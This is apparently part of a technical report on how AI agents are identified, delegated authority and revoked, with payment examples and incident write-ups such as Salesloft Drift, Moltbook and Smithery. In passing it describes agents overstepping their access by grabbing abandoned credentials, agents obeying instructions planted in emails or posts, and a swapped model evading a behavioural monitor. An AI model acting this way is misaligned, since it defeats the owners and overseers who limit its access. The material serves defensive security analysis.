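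|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent shares the invoice agent's identifier | The travel agent pays 4,500 for Alice | min(5,000, 500, 4,500) = 500 | min(5,000, 10,000, 4,500) = 4,500 |
| The travel agent impersonates Alice | The travel agent pays 4,500 for Alice | min(5,000, 500, 4,500) = 500 | min(5,000, 4,500) = 4,500 |
| The token names the director instead of Alice | The invoice agent pays 8,200 for Alice | min(5,000, 10,000, 8,200) = 5,000 | min(50,000, 10,000, 8,200) = 8,200 |

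The payments service does the arithmetic correctly each time, but it approves all three requests when it should have refused them. The company could lower the shared identifier's limit to 500 dollars, but then the invoice agent could not pay invoice 4711.

Rules that compare two principals can fail when identifiers don't match agents one to one. Many companies don't let the person who adds a supplier also approve payments to it. If two agents share an identifier, they appear to be the same agent, so the rule blocks legitimate payments. An agent with two identifiers can add a supplier under one and approve payments to it under the other.

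Even a correct identifier may be ambiguous if the rule uses only part of it. Jones and colleagues note that a service may need both the subject and the issuer (the authority behind the token) to identify an actor uniquely. As long as the company has one authorization server, "alice" can refer to only one person. If it buys another firm and starts accepting tokens from that firm's server, those tokens may use "alice" for someone else, and a rule that looks up only `sub` will give that person the first Alice's limit.

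## What changes when the agents belong to different organisations?

Suppose Alice asks the invoice agent to get a discount for paying invoice 4711 early. The supplier has a billing agent that can take off 2 percent, reducing the bill from 3,200 dollars to 3,136. Both agents can sign messages and open a mutual TLS connection, but their companies share no trust anchor. The billing agent needs to verify that the caller represents a customer, and the invoice agent needs to verify that it is dealing with the supplier rather than an impostor.

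### The missing premise

Line 1 of the payment proof, the trust anchor, is missing because nobody at the supplier has installed the key of the certificate authority at Alice's company. The billing agent therefore can't conclude that the authority that issued the caller's certificate speaks for that company. A criminal could also set up an authority and certify an "invoice agent". Line 8, Alice's delegation, fails for the same reason, because the supplier has no grounds to trust the authorization server that issued the token.

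*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) divides the problem into obtaining another organisation's keys and establishing that they belong to the real organisation. Software can do all of the first part, for example by fetching keys from a public address. The second part requires some initial act that no mechanism can make unnecessary. If a criminal registers a web domain that resembles the supplier's and publishes keys there, the invoice agent can fetch them without an error, and every signature made with them will verify.

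A company can check a partner's first key more carefully when more money is at stake. It has to do this only once per partner, because the partner can then sign each new key with the previous one.

### Accepting another company's issuer

In a federation, one trust domain accepts another's issuer. The supplier's administrator installs the public key of the certificate authority at Alice's company and accepts it only for names in that company's domain. This supplies line 1. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) also mentions shared lists of accepted issuers, and warns that a federation's security may fall to the level of its weakest members.

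If 100 companies all want to deal with one another through separate agreements, they need 4,950, one for each pair. A shared list needs only 100 entries, but every company then relies on whoever maintains it.

### Using an identity provider that both sides accept

Many companies let employees sign in to outside applications through a central identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this arrangement to access between applications. Their draft, from the IETF's OAuth working group, would suit Alice if the supplier's customer portal already accepts sign-ins from her company's identity provider:

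1. Alice signs in to the invoice agent's application, which receives a signed statement about her from the identity provider.
2. The application sends the statement back and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a grant that identifies Alice and the application.
4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at the supplier's server, which applies its own policy and can narrow or refuse the request.
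5. The agent uses the token to ask for the discount.

Alice doesn't have to approve the access again at the supplier's portal. But this method doesn't work between two companies with no existing relationship, because the supplier must already have configured its server to accept the identity provider. A grant also works at only one authorization server. If the portal needs to call a shipping company, it must get a new grant from an identity provider that the shipping company accepts, or use another method.

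The draft doesn't yet specify how to identify the agent. An application may send an actor token, but the draft has no rules for checking it or for adding the agent's name to the grant. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could combine Alice's genuine token with an unrelated actor token to exaggerate the actor's authority. Until an extension covers this, the supplier may be able to identify Alice and the application but not tell which of several agents is acting.

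### Looking the agent up in a registry

The invoice agent may not know which agent to contact. Huang and colleagues propose an Agent Naming Service, inspired by the internet's domain name system, that finds agents by what they can do as well as by name. The invoice agent could search for a billing agent that belongs to this supplier, can grant discounts, runs version 2 or later and has a particular compliance certificate. The service returns a signed record containing the agent's identifier, its address and extracts from its credentials. The invoice agent verifies the record and checks the credentials again when it contacts the billing agent.

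A listing shows only that the registry's operator accepted the registration. Its reliability depends on what the operator checked first, so the operator has the same problem of matching keys to real companies.

### Names that nobody issues

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name an agent can have without a company issuing it. In the version Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) use in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the agent generates a key pair and computes its identifier from the public key. No other agent can claim the identifier as its own without the private key. Other agents look up the identifier, usually on a blockchain, to find the agent's public key and address.

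The identifier doesn't show who owns the agent. For that, the agent presents a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about it from an issuer:

1. The billing agent sends a random challenge, and the invoice agent signs it with its private key.
2. The invoice agent presents a credential in which Alice's company states that this identifier belongs to its invoice agent.
3. The billing agent verifies both signatures and checks whether the issuer has revoked the credential.
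4. The billing agent decides whether to accept this issuer for this kind of statement.

The two companies no longer need a common issuer for names, but step 4 still depends on the missing premise: the supplier needs a reason to believe that the key behind the credential belongs to Alice's company. Huang and colleagues expect that the trusted issuers will usually be government agencies or large IT companies. One of them could vouch for the company's key, but the supplier would have to trust that issuer.

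### What one compromised party can forge

| Arrangement | Whom the supplier has to trust | What an attacker in control of that party can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Federation | The certificate authority at Alice's company | Any agent in that company's trust domain |
| Identity assertion grant | The identity provider | Grants for any of its users, at every application that accepts it |
| Registry | The registry's operator | The key and address listed for any agent |
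| DIDs with verifiable credentials | Every issuer whose statements it accepts | Any statement the issuer is trusted to make, about any agent |

In a federation, damage stays within one company only if the supplier restricts each partner's authority to certifying agents under that partner's own names. Otherwise, one partner's authority could certify an agent in another partner's name.

An attacker who controls the identity provider also needs an application registered with the supplier, because the supplier's server checks which application presents the grant. This requirement adds little protection, since the attacker could sign in to the portal as Alice.

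The damage a dishonest registry operator can do depends on whether the invoice agent also checks credentials from an independent issuer. If it does, the operator can hide the right agent or send the invoice agent to a different genuine one, but can't make an impostor pass the check. Huang and colleagues list secure lookup as the defence against a compromised naming service, but while it protects the record in transit, it doesn't stop the operator from signing a false one.

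A compromised credential issuer can create a new agent and certify it as belonging to Alice's company, although it can't sign as the existing invoice agent because it doesn't have that agent's private key. A supplier that has never dealt with the real invoice agent would find the new one equally convincing. Using the blockchain also requires some trust. Ramil and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of its computers are faulty, so a network of 100 can tolerate 33 faulty computers.

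### Carrying Alice's authority across the boundary

Even if the supplier can identify the invoice agent, it still has to determine what Alice authorised. Reece, a consultant, argues in a problem statement that no widely deployed mechanism lets an organisation independently check a whole chain of delegations from another organisation while also supporting revocation and a joint audit trail. The statement is an individual draft that the WIMSE working group hasn't adopted. Reece filed a patent disclosure relating to it in July, according to *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026).

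Suppose the invoice agent passes the negotiation to the treasury agent, which contacts the supplier. A token from an ordinary exchange can list both agents, but the supplier can't verify from it that the treasury agent received no more authority than the invoice agent had. The supplier has to rely on the server that issued the token. The supplier also can't always verify that every step kept Alice as the person behind the request. If a step replaced her with a director, the supplier might accept a much larger commitment.

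The supplier could ask Alice's company about each request. Asking takes time, fails when the company's server is down, and reveals to the company when and where its agent uses its authority. Reece therefore wants the supplier to be able to decide using only the request and information it has already stored.

Revocation is slower when the agents belong to different organisations. If a supplier updates its list of revoked credentials every ten minutes, a revoked agent may be able to keep negotiating for almost that long. Reece requires the supplier to refuse requests once its list exceeds a maximum age.

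Some deals also need a person's approval at the last moment. Alice's company might require this for any agreement above 3,000 dollars. Reece wants that requirement to be attached to the delegated authority so that no agent can remove it. The approval must apply to one exact action and work only once, and a refused request must not use it up. Otherwise, if Alice had approved a deal for 3,136 dollars, someone could use up her approval by submitting a request for 3,137 dollars that would be refused, and she would have to approve the deal again.

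Two groups of developers reported to Reece that their software ties an approval to an exact action and accepts it only once. Neither group's software can yet carry the approval requirement through the chain of delegations. Reece takes this as a sign that current token formats can't express the requirement, though two self-reported implementations are weak evidence. Reece also claims to have software that exercises all ten requirements in the draft, but leaves the details to later documents.

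### A new design or extended standards

Huang and colleagues argue that adapting existing protocols isn't enough. In their example, an agent at AlphaCorp wants an agent at BetaInc to process data. OAuth and the older sign-in standard SAML are designed for cases where both sides rely on an established identity provider. Without one, the companies may need a shared secret or custom API key for every pair of agents. Permissions in these protocols are also often too broad and fixed for agents whose tasks keep changing. Huang and colleagues propose a replacement that combines DIDs, verifiable credentials and the naming service with a central controller that can end an agent's sessions across several protocols.

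The controller complicates a decentralised design because companies that don't trust one another have to agree on who runs it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a consortium could run it. However, they rate federation as highly suitable for groups of businesses and a decentralised design as only moderately suitable, which favours federation for Alice's company and its regular suppliers.

Ramil and colleagues make a stronger case for leaving out the central registrar. People can copy, modify and retire agents within moments, on platforms that don't trust one another, and no single registrar covers all those platforms. Ramil and colleagues also criticise Huang and colleagues for relying on outside issuers to vouch for an agent's model. If an attacker takes over the issuer and swaps the model, the issuer can certify the replacement.

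Ramil and colleagues' remedy is to compare an agent's behaviour with its registered baseline. In their worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time differs from the norm by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 triggers one. A malicious model that took 230 milliseconds would pass, and a swapped model that obeys instructions in suppliers' emails might be just as fast as the original. The proof that the check detects tampering holds only if the tampering changes some measured behaviour by more than the permitted amount, a limit they acknowledge.

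The case for extending existing standards is mostly practical. Companies already run identity providers and authorization servers, and an identity assertion grant lets the supplier keep control of its own tokens. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes adding a verifiable record of each delegation to ordinary access tokens, which would address part of Reece's complaint without replacing OAuth. But the supplier would still need a reason to accept an issuer from an organisation it doesn't know.

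The two camps overlap more than a reader would expect from their arguments. Ramil and colleagues plan to build on existing credential standards and let people sign in through OAuth, and they describe SPIFFE as complementary to their design.

Neither decentralised proposal is a tested system. Huang and colleagues have published demonstration code for agent identities but leave performance measurements to future work. Ramil and colleagues offer proofs and a worked example but no experiment. They cite Microsoft Entra Verified ID and a European Union blockchain service as large deployments of DIDs and verifiable credentials. These are evidence that the components work at scale, but not that agents can use them to deal safely with strangers.

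### What a signature can't tell a stranger

A valid signature from the billing agent, like a signed agent card, doesn't show that the agent does its job well. An issuer can certify that an agent passed a test, but this is only the issuer's judgment, and the agent may have changed since. Huang and colleagues also suggest signed ratings from other agents, but a criminal could create 50 agents and have them give one another validly signed praise. Ramil and colleagues would charge a fee to register each agent, which only discourages fraud that earns less than the fees.

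The signature doesn't show that the agent is honest either. Reece explicitly excludes cases where an agent misuses authority it legitimately holds, for example after a prompt injection.

Proof that an agent belongs to a company does not show that the company authorized this deal. To show that, the supplier needs a delegation that covers the discount, the amount and the invoice. Even then, if the invoice agent also has Alice's password for the supplier's portal, it can bypass the delegation's limits. An approval signed by Alice can prove which text the system was supposed to show her, but not that she saw or understood it.

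If the supplier refuses to honour the discount, Alice's company can use the signed messages as evidence of what the billing agent agreed to. Ramil and colleagues point out that their system can identify a liable owner but can't make that owner pay more than the collateral locked in advance. To recover the other 64 dollars, Alice's company would have to persuade the supplier or go to court.

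## What fails when a lower layer is compromised or left out?

The payments service relies on an issuer, an identifier, a credential, a channel and an access rule to approve invoice 4711. An attacker can take control of any of these, or the company can leave one out. A company that never sets up certificates, for example, normally switches off the check for them too, because the service would otherwise refuse every caller without one and nobody would get paid. The service then approves payments on less evidence.

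In what follows, Alice can still pay up to 5,000 dollars at a time, and the list of approved suppliers also specifies each supplier's bank account. A thief can therefore profit only by controlling an approved supplier or changing the list.

### A stolen signing key

The company's two issuers are its SPIRE server, which signs the agents' certificates, and its authorization server, which signs their tokens. A thief who copies the token-signing key can forge a token that names any employee and any agent. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US government agencies and their cloud providers, warns that a stolen signing key gives attackers "virtually unfettered access to connected systems".

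The payments service is slightly better protected, because it compares the agent in the token with the agent on the mutual TLS connection, so the thief also needs an agent's certificate. If he has the certificate-signing key too, he can make one and pose as any agent acting for any employee. The signature, expiry and audience checks all pass because he created the token himself. If the service reads spending limits from the token, he can choose those too. The supplier list and any limits in the service's own records still apply.

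If a thief uses a stolen signing key to forge a token, the payments log can show an ordinary payment by the invoice agent for Alice. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo says that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory IETF draft, has the authorization server record the unique identifier of each token it issues. The company can then search for payments made with tokens that are missing from that record. This doesn't help if the thief controls the server itself, since he can have it issue and record whatever he wants.

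The damage also depends on how widely other systems accept the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require each key to have the narrowest reasonable scope, such as one customer, so that a key stolen from a provider's commercial service can't sign tokens for its government service.

A company with no issuer has nobody to vouch for each agent's key. According to Carleton, the person who creates an agent often isn't allowed to set up credentials for it, so companies end up sharing one credential among all their agents. Anyone who steals it can act as any of them.

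### A wrong name or a stolen credential

An agent can receive another agent's permissions even when nothing has been stolen. Suppose the company retires the invoice agent and later gives its name to a test agent. The test agent's certificate is genuine, and the payments service correctly finds the invoice agent's permissions under that name. Whoever controls the test agent can now make payments, up to the limits for that name. The log records both agents under the same name, and only their registration dates distinguish them. Carleton therefore forbids reusing an identifier.

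If the agent uses Alice's login, her limit still applies to an attacker who hijacks the agent, but the risk score in the payment rule becomes much less informative. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by a working group at the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains a common sign-in standard, points out that rate limits and anomaly detection assume one actor with consistent habits behind each credential. A score based on Alice's and the agent's combined behaviour may not reflect a change in how either behaves.

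Someone who steals the agent's private key and certificate can pose as the agent until the certificate expires or the company revokes it. They still need Alice's sign-in to get a new token for her. The log records their actions under the agent's name, perhaps with an unfamiliar network address. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest registering devices or addresses so that a stolen token doesn't work from anywhere else.

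If the service doesn't require a credential, anyone who can reach it can claim to be "invoice-agent", and the service will apply that agent's limit to them.

### A faulty channel or access rule

If the service can't check a signed amount, an attacker who controls the gateway can change Alice's payment from $3,200 to $4,900, which is still below her limit. The agent's log then contains $3,200 and the payments log $4,900, and someone has to compare the two to notice the change.

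If the company leaves out encryption, an eavesdropper can copy a bearer token and reuse it. Even if the token is bound to a key, an attacker who can alter traffic may be able to change an order whose body the agent didn't sign.

If an access rule is faulty, the service identifies the requester correctly but allows or refuses the wrong requests. An attacker with administrator rights might raise Alice's limit to 50,000 dollars or add his own company to the supplier list. If there is no rule, the travel agent can pay any amount to anyone.

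| Fault | What the attacker can do | Checks that pass but prove little | What still limits the damage | What the payments log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signing keys stolen | Pose as any agent or employee | Signature, expiry, audience and key | The service's own limits and supplier list | Ordinary payments under real names |
| No issuer | Act as any agent that shares the key | Comparison of the key | One limit for all agents, supplier list | The same account on every line |
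| Identifier reused | Use another agent's permissions | Certificate and token | Limits for that name | One name for two agents |
| No separate identifier | Do whatever Alice may do | Password, risk score | Alice's limit, supplier list | Alice, whoever acted |
| Credential stolen | Act as the agent for a time | Proof of the private key | Alice's sign-in, limits, supplier list | The agent, perhaps at a new address |
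| No credential | Claim any name | Lookup of the name | Limits for that name, supplier list | Whatever name the caller wrote |
| Channel compromised | Alter orders | Certificate and token | A signed amount, limits, supplier list | A false amount under the right names |
| Channel unprotected | Read orders, reuse bearer tokens | Signature on the token | Key-bound tokens, limits, supplier list | Extra payments under the right names |
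| Access rule altered | Pay more, or pay a new supplier | The rule itself | Limits outside the service, such as the bank's | The right names and amounts |
| No access rule | Pay anything through any agent | None, as identity checks remain sound | The account balance | The right names and amounts |

### Tracing the damage

A bad rule is easier to investigate than a forged identity. Suppose the payments service made 2,000 payments while Alice's limit was wrongly set at 50,000 dollars. The company can search the log for her payments above 5,000 dollars, find perhaps a dozen, and ask her about each one. If the log records the policy version behind each decision, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, the company can also see when the altered rule took effect.

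Suppose a thief forged the invoice agent's certificate and tokens instead. Any of the 2,000 payments could be his, and nothing in the payments log distinguishes his payments from Alice's. The company has to check every payment against another record, such as the authorization server's log or Alice's notes.

Tracing a payment doesn't recover the money. The names in the log are also useful only if the attacker couldn't edit it, and somebody who can rewrite payment rules may well have that access. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records that reveal tampering.

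### Permission to create agents

Access rules also determine who can register an agent, so a fault in access control, the top layer, can corrupt identity, the bottom layer. Suppose the company lets every developer add registration entries to the SPIRE server. One developer adds an entry that gives the invoice agent's identifier to a program on his own machine. The server then issues that program a genuine certificate, so the developer doesn't need to steal a key. The payments service can't distinguish his program from the real agent. The company can find evidence of the change in its registration log, if it keeps one and the developer used his own account.

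Carleton's proposal makes this permission more powerful. An authorization server must accept an agent it has never seen before if an approved issuer vouches for it. The company then doesn't have to register each agent with every service, but anyone who controls the issuer can invent agents and choose their groups and roles, which the service translates into permissions. Carleton limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer of an agent platform. The draft's security section is still only a list of topics, so it doesn't yet analyze this risk.

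A company should therefore guard the right to register agents more closely than the right to make payments, because a bad registration rule affects every service that accepts the resulting certificates, not just the payments service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that at least two people take part whenever staff handle valuable keys manually. The same precaution would suit the registration of any agent that can move money.

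### How long a thief has access

Let *L* be the remaining lifetime of a stolen credential, *D* the time the company takes to detect the theft, and *R* the time it takes to revoke the credential. The thief's access lasts for whichever is shorter:

*E* = min(*L*, *D* + *R*)

Suppose detection takes ten days and revocation takes an hour. The last column assumes the thief makes one $5,000 payment every five minutes.

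| Stolen credential | Remaining lifetime | Detection plus revocation | Exposure | Most he could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 90 days | 10 days 1 hour | 10 days 1 hour | $14,460,000 |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 10 days 1 hour | 1 hour | $60,000 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 days 1 hour | 5 minutes | $5,000 |

The first amount is unrealistic, since the risk score or an empty account would probably stop him long before he reached it. The ratio between the exposures is more informative. Detecting the theft in one day instead of ten would reduce the API key's exposure to 25 hours, but wouldn't change either token's exposure.

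Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last no more than one hour. The OpenID Foundation group prefers lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, but its members have seen tokens in production that last four months.

The formula also assumes that revocation works. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. *R* is then effectively infinite, and the exposure is *L*. A thief with a new four-month token could use it for about 120 days, however quickly the company noticed the theft.

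Short lifetimes help much less if the thief can also renew. He might have a refresh token, which is a longer-lasting credential for getting new access tokens, or he might be running code inside the agent. He can keep renewing until the company detects him and blocks renewal, and the last token may then work until it expires. If each token lasts for *ℓ*, the worst case is:

*E* = *D* + *R* + *ℓ*

With the same 10 days and 1 hour, the exposure lasts 10 days and 2 hours for one-hour tokens, and 10 days, 1 hour and 5 minutes for five-minute tokens. Both are slightly longer than with the API key.

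Checking the agent again at each renewal could stop a thief on another machine sooner, but not a thief whose code changes nothing the check measures.

Carleton forbids refresh tokens. The agent has to present a new signed statement from its platform each time it needs an access token, so the company can cut off renewal by having the platform stop signing. After that, a thief keeps access for at most the lifetime of the last statement plus the lifetime of the access token obtained with it. The sample statement in the draft is valid for five minutes, so with a one-hour token the thief would have up to 65 minutes.

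### The order of repair

Suppose the company discovers at 9:00 that somebody is forging tokens, and it cancels every token it can find. At 9:01 the thief signs another one with a new identifier. The revocation list doesn't contain that identifier, so the payments service accepts the token. The company could repeat this all day. Galluzzo and Regenscheid don't set out an order of repair, but one follows from how the layers depend on one another:

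1. Secure the issuer. The company replaces the signing key and removes the old public key from the list that services download. It also deletes any registration entries the attacker added, because the repaired server would otherwise certify his program again.
2. Reissue the agents' credentials with new key pairs. A new certificate for an old key would also work for anyone who had copied that key.
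3. End open sessions. Mutual TLS checks the certificate when a connection opens, so the thief's connection may stay open after the company withdraws the certificate. If the company did this before step 2, he could reconnect with the old credential.
4. Cancel delegated tokens, including those that other agents got by exchange. While the thief had an open session, he could simply request more.
5. Review the access rules. The company needs reliable names to work out who changed a rule and who took advantage of it.

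Replacing an issuer's stolen signing key interrupts normal work. In a routine key change, services accept both the old and new keys for a while. After a theft, that overlap would let the thief keep using forged tokens, so the company has to skip it. Every genuine token signed with the old key then fails, and the agents can't work until they receive new credentials. Services may also store a copy of the old public key, and each one keeps accepting forged tokens until it updates that copy.

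In the meantime, the company can disable automatic payments and require a person's approval, as the Coalition for Secure AI suggests. A rule that refuses everybody works even when the service can't identify anyone. A rule that requires approval from Alice's manager is weaker, because the thief can forge that approval if the manager signs in through the compromised issuer.

The repair has to begin at the lowest damaged layer. If the issuer hasn't been compromised and the thief has only one token, the company can start by cancelling that token. A company that doesn't know the lowest damaged layer should start with the issuer.

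### Reaching the sub-agents

Cancelling delegated tokens is difficult because one token can be used to obtain many others, which may stay valid after the company cancels the original. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that cancelling every access token linked to one user can be extremely complicated, "if not technically impossible", when services check tokens independently.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants revocation to cascade, so that ending one delegation also ends every delegation below it. When the authorization server exchanges one token for another, it has to record the link between them so that a revocation service can find the tokens descended from a revoked one and announce their identifiers.

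The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, gives systems a common way to send such announcements. Kasselman and colleagues list signals such as a revoked session, a disabled account or a suspected replay. A service that receives one should end its sessions with the agent, discard stored tokens or recheck its policy. But Kasselman and colleagues leave subscribing optional, so a service that hasn't subscribed won't receive the signals.

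Delays in revocation can add up along the chain. Suppose tokens last five minutes and the company revokes the invoice agent's delegation at 10:00. The treasury agent got its token at 9:59 and has not been notified of the revocation. At 10:03 it exchanges that token for a new one, which the transfer agent can use until 10:08. Another exchange could extend the access again. The authorization server can prevent this by refusing to exchange a token whose parent the company has revoked, or at least by never letting a new token outlast the old one.

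When the company blocks the treasury agent's credential, a sub-agent that borrows it loses access. A sub-agent with its own API key keeps working, and so can one that still has a refresh token from a finished task. NIST warns that an agent may find such abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. Carleton adds that there is no signal yet for notifying an authorization server that an agent has permanently retired.

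A service that doesn't receive notices can check each token with the authorization server or against a downloaded list. These checks carry the same risks of downtime and delay as they do between companies.

Services also have to authenticate the notices they receive. If they use the compromised issuer's key to do so, the thief can send false notices and shut down the genuine invoice agent. Even a genuine notice may arrive halfway through a payment. The Coalition for Secure AI allows short grace periods for operations in progress but favours rapid revocation when the risk is high, because a grace period could also let a fraudulent payment finish.

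## What do incidents and measurements show?

In August 2025, thieves copied data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. They used tokens issued to Drift, an AI chatbot that those companies had connected to their accounts. The tokens alone gave the thieves access, so they didn't have to manipulate the chatbot.

### Stolen tokens at Drift

The break-in began months earlier. Drift's owner, Salesloft, had Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigate, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes Salesloft's account of the findings. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that gave Drift access to its customers'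 other services.

Between 8 and 18 August, the thieves used these tokens to export large amounts of data. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025), they didn't exploit any flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine and customers had allowed Drift to read the records, so the requests passed Salesforce's checks even though they came from the thieves rather than Drift.

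Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to Malpedia, a reference site on malware and hacking groups, the thieves also searched the exported data for credentials to other systems, such as Amazon access keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the data stolen from it, replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

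The repair had to expand as investigators found that more tokens had been stolen. Google published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) on 26 August. Two days later, Google updated the report to confirm that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all active Drift tokens. Google revoked the affected email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*. The Record reported that Salesloft also took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials.

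The thieves copied Cloudflare's data from 12 to 17 August, but Salesforce and Salesloft didn't notify Cloudflare until 23 August, according to The Record. Short-lived access tokens might not have helped much during that time, because the thieves had also taken refresh tokens.

It is still unclear what failed first. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into GitHub or Amazon's cloud, AWS. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, which made GitHub "a security dependency of AWS". This is SpecterOps' inference, and Salesloft has not published a finding that confirms it. If the inference is right, the security of a customer's Salesforce data depended on a GitHub account that the customer had probably never heard of. Binding the tokens to private keys would have helped only if Drift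 had kept those keys where the intruder couldn't use them.

### Missing access rules at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Each agent has an API key that controls its account. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz reported to Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read those keys.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the fault to a single setting. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service, and its web pages contained a Supabase key that any visitor could find. Supabase designs this key to be public. It only identifies the project, and separate rules determine which rows of each table a caller may read or change. Moltbook hadn't set those rules, so anyone with the key had access to the entire database.

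The first fault was in access control, the top layer, but it also made the credentials underneath unreliable, because the database contained API keys for 1.5 million registered agents and anyone who copied a key could post as that agent. The database also contained private messages, some of which included keys for OpenAI accounts, so a missing rule at Moltbook exposed accounts at another company. Wiz could also edit existing posts, and an attacker could have used that access to plant instructions for other agents to read.

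The right database rules would have kept Moltbook's keys secret, but a key would still have shown only that somebody had registered an account. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, and its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook finished the repair at 01:00. The repair took four rounds because Wiz kept finding more open tables and permissions. All four rounds changed what callers could read or write, but the company also has to replace the keys to stop anyone who copied one beforehand. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

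### An overpowered token at Smithery

Smithery is a directory of MCP servers that also hosts many of them, building each from code that its developer submits. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, discovered that a submission could make the build system use a folder outside the submitted code. Its researchers entered "..", which means the folder one level up, and obtained the contents of the build account's home folder. These included a token for Fly.io, the cloud service on which Smithery ran its servers.

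The build system used this token to store finished server images. But Fly.io uses the same type of token for its image store and its machine controls, and Smithery's token had permission for both. The token covered 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and anyone holding it could run commands on them. The researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found a client's API key for Brave, a search service.

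That client had sent its key to the right server. Encryption in transit couldn't protect the key from someone who controlled that server, and Brave would have accepted the key from anyone who had it.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian says it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A check on the folder name would have prevented the leak. A token limited to storing images would still have leaked, but its holder couldn't have used it to run commands on more than 3,000 applications.

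### A customer database with no login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler fault, found in a scan of the internet for MCP servers. A company had connected one to its customer records for internal use but hadn't set up authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

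The server didn't authenticate callers, so it couldn't restrict the records to particular callers. The server itself had permission to read the records, and any system behind it would have received a stranger's query as a normal request from the server. Zhou and colleagues notified the company and had the vulnerability listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510.

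Attackers can also steal credentials from developers' computers. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) summarises another group's analysis of a 2025 attack that used malicious versions of the software package Nx. The attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, partly by running AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. The Hacker News (2026) mentions a similar attack that used LiteLLM packages to harvest cloud credentials and API tokens. In both attacks, malicious code ran on the developer's machine, where it could read any key file that the developer could.

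### Where the 53 percent figure comes from

These cases don't show how common weak credentials are. The most often quoted figures are that 53 percent of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers use static keys and only 8.5 percent use OAuth. Ganesan, for example, presents them as results from an analysis of 5,205 servers.

Astrix, a company that sells products for managing software credentials, published *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Astrix searched GitHub for projects that looked like MCP servers, starting with the most popular, and downloaded each project's README file, or introductory page. It then used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in the 5,205 files. Astrix didn't run the servers or examine their code.

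About 30 percent of the projects were not real servers. That leaves roughly 3,600, so the number usually quoted is a count of files, not servers. The model also put 26.4 percent of servers in an "unknown" category, which Skverer partly attributes to the model's difficulty identifying credential types. The three categories add up to 88 percent, which matches the share of servers that Skverer says require credentials. If every unknown server used OAuth, OAuth's share would rise from 8.5 to 35 percent, and if they all used static keys, the static share would rise from 53 to 79 percent. Static keys would be more common in either case, but the exact percentages are much less certain than they look.

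The sample favors popular projects, which may handle credentials differently from obscure ones. Skverer argues that the sample is reliable because it covers about 19 percent of an estimated 20,000 servers, but its size doesn't correct for this bias.

The figure also describes only one of two connections. If the invoice agent looks up a supplier through an MCP server, the agent may need a credential for the server, and the server may need another for the supplier directory. Skverer's figures mainly concern the connection from the server to the directory. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that static keys are common there because many of the services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so developers have to use API keys.

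### Scans of live servers

Zhou and colleagues measured the first connection, between client and server. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

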